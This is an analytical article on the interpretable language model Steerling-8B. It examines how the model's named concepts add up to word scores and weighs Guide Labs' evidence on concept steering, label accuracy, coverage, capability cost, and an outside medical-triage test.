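The definition applies to one kind of explanation at a time, such as the contribution of each concept to a predicted word. It also requires a stated set of interventions whose effects the explanation should predict. A model is inherently interpretable in this sense if its training procedure produces models that meet these conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
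- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If a word's score changes by $\Delta\ell$ and the explanation implied a change of $\hat\Delta\ell$, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training exposed the model to interventions of this kind.
- Interpretation: the description that people see is accurate about what the variable encodes.
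- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

An explanation can meet the first three conditions and still mislead through concept leakage, which violates the interpretation condition. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

### How concepts add up to a word

Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words. To write new text, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens, fills them in over several steps, and then moves on to the next block.

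For each masked position, a large network called a transformer computes a vector $h$. An ordinary language model would multiply $h$ by a vector $W_y$ for each candidate word $y$ to obtain that word's score. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The sum covers 33,732 named concepts, each with an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a fixed vector $K_i$. Most are subjects, and about 80 are tones. The second part, $\hat u$, is a similar sum over about 101,000 concepts that the model learned without names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each word's score splits in the same way:

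$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \hat u\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

The table works through this for the gap in "The script was ___", with invented numbers and only two active named concepts.

| Part | Contribution to "dreadful" | Contribution to "clever" |
|---|---|---|
| "film criticism" | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |
| "negative tone" | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 × (−1.0) = −0.4 |
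| Unnamed concepts | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Score | 8.0 | 7.0 |

If these were the only candidates, "dreadful" would have a probability of 73%. Setting "negative tone" to 0 changes the scores to 7.8 and 7.4, and the probability falls to 60%. Setting "film criticism" to 0 lowers both scores by 0.8 and leaves the probability at 73%, even though this concept contributes more to "dreadful" than "negative tone" does. Guide Labs ranks concepts by their contribution to the word the model produced, so the top of the list may include concepts that had no effect on the choice between words.

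### What the algebra guarantees

The sum is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual by subtraction, as $h$ minus the two concept parts. Even if someone replaced every concept vector with a random one, the residual would change to compensate and the scores would still add up. Unless someone edits a concept, the output layer receives the same $h$ as it would without the concept layer. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) rewrites the architecture in about 30 lines of code. One line subtracts the concepts from the hidden state, and the next adds them back.

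Steerling-8B therefore differs from a bottleneck in the original sense, where the classifier receives only the concept scores. Its concepts are terms in the sum that gives each word's score, so nativeness follows from the algebra, but only in the weak sense that random vectors would also satisfy. Training has to make the concepts matter. Guide Labs randomly blanks out parts of the residual during training, so the output layer cannot always rely on it. It also replaces the predicted concepts with labelled ones, every time at first and about half the time later.

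If someone edits an activation at the concept layer and leaves everything else fixed, agreement also holds by algebra, with a tolerance of 0. The explanation therefore cannot fail this test, just as it cannot fail when someone zeroes a coefficient in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network. The test also covers only one prediction, because once an edit changes a word, the rest of the text depends on how the transformer responds to that word.

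Even an exactly predictable edit can have unwanted effects. In the example, removing "negative tone" raises the score of "clever" by 0.4, because the concept had been lowering it. Guide Labs found that subtracting a concept for academic publishing promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Its suppression method therefore lowers only the scores of words that the concept had made more likely.

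### Whether training covers the interventions

Validity can hold only through training. It largely holds for missing words, because masked text is normal input for Steerling-8B, as it was for the RoBERTa models that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar trained with masks. Guide Labs, however, scores the importance of input words with integrated gradients, which moves a word's vector in small steps from the mask symbol to the actual word and adds up the gradients along the way. The model was trained on the two ends of this path but not on the vectors in between, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the steps as states the model was trained on.

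For concepts, validity depends on where someone intervenes. Training replaces predicted activations with labelled ones, which is itself an intervention, so it prepares the model for edits at the concept layer. But Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers of the transformer. Pretraining included no such additions, and their effect passes through the rest of the transformer, so it can't be predicted from the exact sum.

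Guide Labs tested this kind of steering on the pretrained model with 72 randomly chosen concepts and compared it with putting each concept's name and description in the prompt. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, both on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
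| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. For about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, the activation stayed near 0 however strong the steering was. Guide Labs attributes both problems to the missing training, which means the pretrained model did not meet the validity condition for this intervention. The company then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens and included a phase devoted to steering, so these scores do not describe the finished model.

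### Whether the names are accurate

Interpretation depends first on the labels. Nobody could label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages. Another language model rated the smaller model's labels on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

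For 100 concepts, nine annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given label. They reported a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. Eight annotators then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names taken from similar concepts.

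This is good evidence that most of the names make sense to people, but it isn't evidence about Steerling-8B, because the word lists came from the labelled passages, not the model's activations. The activation called "sports" could respond to something other than sports even if everyone agreed on what the word list meant.

The other measurements do concern the model. Its concept loss, the average error in predicting the labels, is 0.002. A model that ignored the text could score about the same. A passage has only about 8 of the 33,732 labels, so giving every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would produce a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text, so the model clearly learned to predict the labels. With so many concepts, it can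 still make many mistakes. If the AUC holds for the concepts within a passage, a concept that is present would rank below about 1,300 absent ones on average.

The training signal also says little about which word a concept belongs to. Labels apply to whole passages, and the model combines its activations at the masked positions into one probability:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

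One activation close to 1 would satisfy a label, but so would activations of 0.1 at 30 positions, which together give a probability of 96%. An explanation of a single word depends on the activation at that word, which the labels leave largely undetermined.

A language model also rated how well each concept's name matched the words whose scores the concept's vector raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This rating measures the concept's effect on the output, not what activates the concept. A "sports" concept that also responded to gender might still promote "team" and "football" and receive a high rating.

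Guide Labs also measures how far the named and unnamed parts vary together, since overlap would make it unclear which part to credit. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, where lower is better. Two extrapolations from smaller models had predicted 2.16 and 0.62. The measure detects only linear dependence, so a low value would not rule out shared information. Unlike the measurements of Parisini and colleagues, none of these tests directly for leakage.

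### How much of the prediction the concepts cover

Coverage can be established only by measurement. Guide Labs calculates it from the sizes of the three parts of a word's score:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|},$$

where $\hat k$ is the sum over the named concepts. The average for Steerling-8B is 87.6%. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not reveal how much of the prediction a reader could understand. In the example, the named concepts contribute 1.0 to "dreadful", the unnamed ones 6.0 and the residual 1.0. The formula gives 87.5%, but the named concepts account for only 12.5%.

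The interpretation condition requires an accurate description of every variable in the explanation, but the unnamed concepts have no descriptions. Excluding them could reduce the explanation's coverage to far below 87.6%, while including them means the explanation contains about 101,000 unnamed variables. The unnamed concepts are also trained to reproduce whatever part of $h$ the labelled concepts miss, so they act much like a residual, although the formula counts them as concepts.

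Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also give concepts a high percentage when their contributions cancel out. If the named concepts contributed 10 to a score, the unnamed ones −10 and the residual 1, the formula would give 95%, although the final score would equal the residual.

Removing a part of the model is a better test than the ratio of whether the model needs that part. Guide Labs reports that dropping the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but the unnamed concepts may have compensated for its absence. Dropping both the residual and the unnamed concepts would show how well the model predicts from the named concepts, which people can read. Guide Labs also trained small models without a residual, which raises the concept contribution to 100% by construction, but it kept the residual because those models lost too much capability.

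### What the constraints cost

To test whether interpretability makes a model less capable, Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of compute that varied a thousandfold. It concludes that the layer reduces capability by a small amount that stays the same at larger scales. One reason to expect this is that the concept library does not grow with the model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

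The fitted curves are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. They imply that with unlimited computing power, models with the concept layer would reach a lower loss than models without it (1.94 against 2.66 for diffusion models, the gap-filling kind). It is hard to see why a constraint would lower the loss. A more likely explanation, which Guide Labs acknowledges, is that the large library limits the performance of the smallest models and so makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The uncertainty ranges for the two losses also overlap. The curve for models with the layer predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72, but measuring how much the layer worsens performance would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same training and no concept layer.

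Guide Labs reports an average benchmark score within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The pretrained model had been much weaker, scoring 29.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 14.0% on a set of school maths problems. Guide Labs attributes these low scores to masking too many words late in training and to a shortage of maths and computer code in the training text. A short trial with lighter masking and a better mix of texts raised the scores to 41.6% and 32.8%. Because the concept layer was still in place, the improvement supports the company's explanation, though the layer itself may also lower scores by a smaller amount.

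### An outside test

Guide Labs built the model, chose the measures and ran nearly all the tests. No outside group appears to have tested the five conditions directly. In the most relevant outside experiment, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use the February release's concepts to correct its mistakes in medical triage (*Interpretability without actionability*).

They asked the model whether patient messages described a hazard that needed action. The model detected 47 of 132 hazards written by a doctor and missed 85. They then set the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with successful detection to 0, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Setting randomly chosen concepts to 0 corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, and the difference was not statistically significant.

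Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's internal representation, partly because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But few of the 33,732 concepts should apply to any one message, and the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts per message.

A bigger problem is that the model could hardly tell hazards from harmless messages. Across all 400 messages in the study, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages. After the random edits, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had detected. A model that flagged about a third of messages at random each time would produce similar rates. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that the model had no training to follow instructions, which may explain the poor performance. Basu and colleagues also scored the answers by searching for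 keywords.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the concepts could control a model that was competent at the task. It also didn't compare the change in each word's score with the change that the sum predicts, so it didn't test whether the two agree. But it counts against assuming that people can correct a model's mistakes just because its concepts have names.

### The network below the concept layer

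The transformer that computes $h$ holds about 96% of the parameters, and none of the five conditions requires explaining how it works. In the example, the explanation shows that "negative tone" added 0.2 to the score of "dreadful", but not why "negative tone" had an activation of 0.4. The sum would be the same whether that activation came from complaints about the acting or from the name of a director whose films received hostile reviews in the training data.

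The explanation could also give the wrong order of events. The transformer might select "dreadful" in its middle layers, and the concept layer might then infer a negative tone from a vector that already encodes the chosen word, much as the bird classifiers may have inferred leg colour from the species. A reader will naturally assume the reverse, that the model detected a negative tone and therefore chose "dreadful". Setting "negative tone" to 0 would lower the score by exactly 0.2 in either case, so a test of the agreement condition could not distinguish them.

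Some of this can be tested. An evaluator could mask the director's name and see whether the "negative tone" activation falls, which is a fair test for a model trained on masked text. Patching activations in the middle layers could help show whether the choice of word came before the concept. Such experiments would examine what causes the concept's activation, which the published explanations take as their starting point.

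In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs replies that inherent interpretability is "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", not a claim about every neuron or attention head. This is reasonable, because a limited claim that others can check is more useful than a broad one they can't. But the guarantee covers only how the concepts add up to a score, and most people who ask why a model produced a word also want to know how it arrived at those concepts.

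These limits can also get lost in public descriptions of the model. Steerling-8B retrieves training passages that resemble its output, using vectors from a different model that a small network matches with its own. According to the technical report, this measures similarity, not influence, but Guide Labs' release announcement described the feature as tracing the output to the training data that "drove" it.
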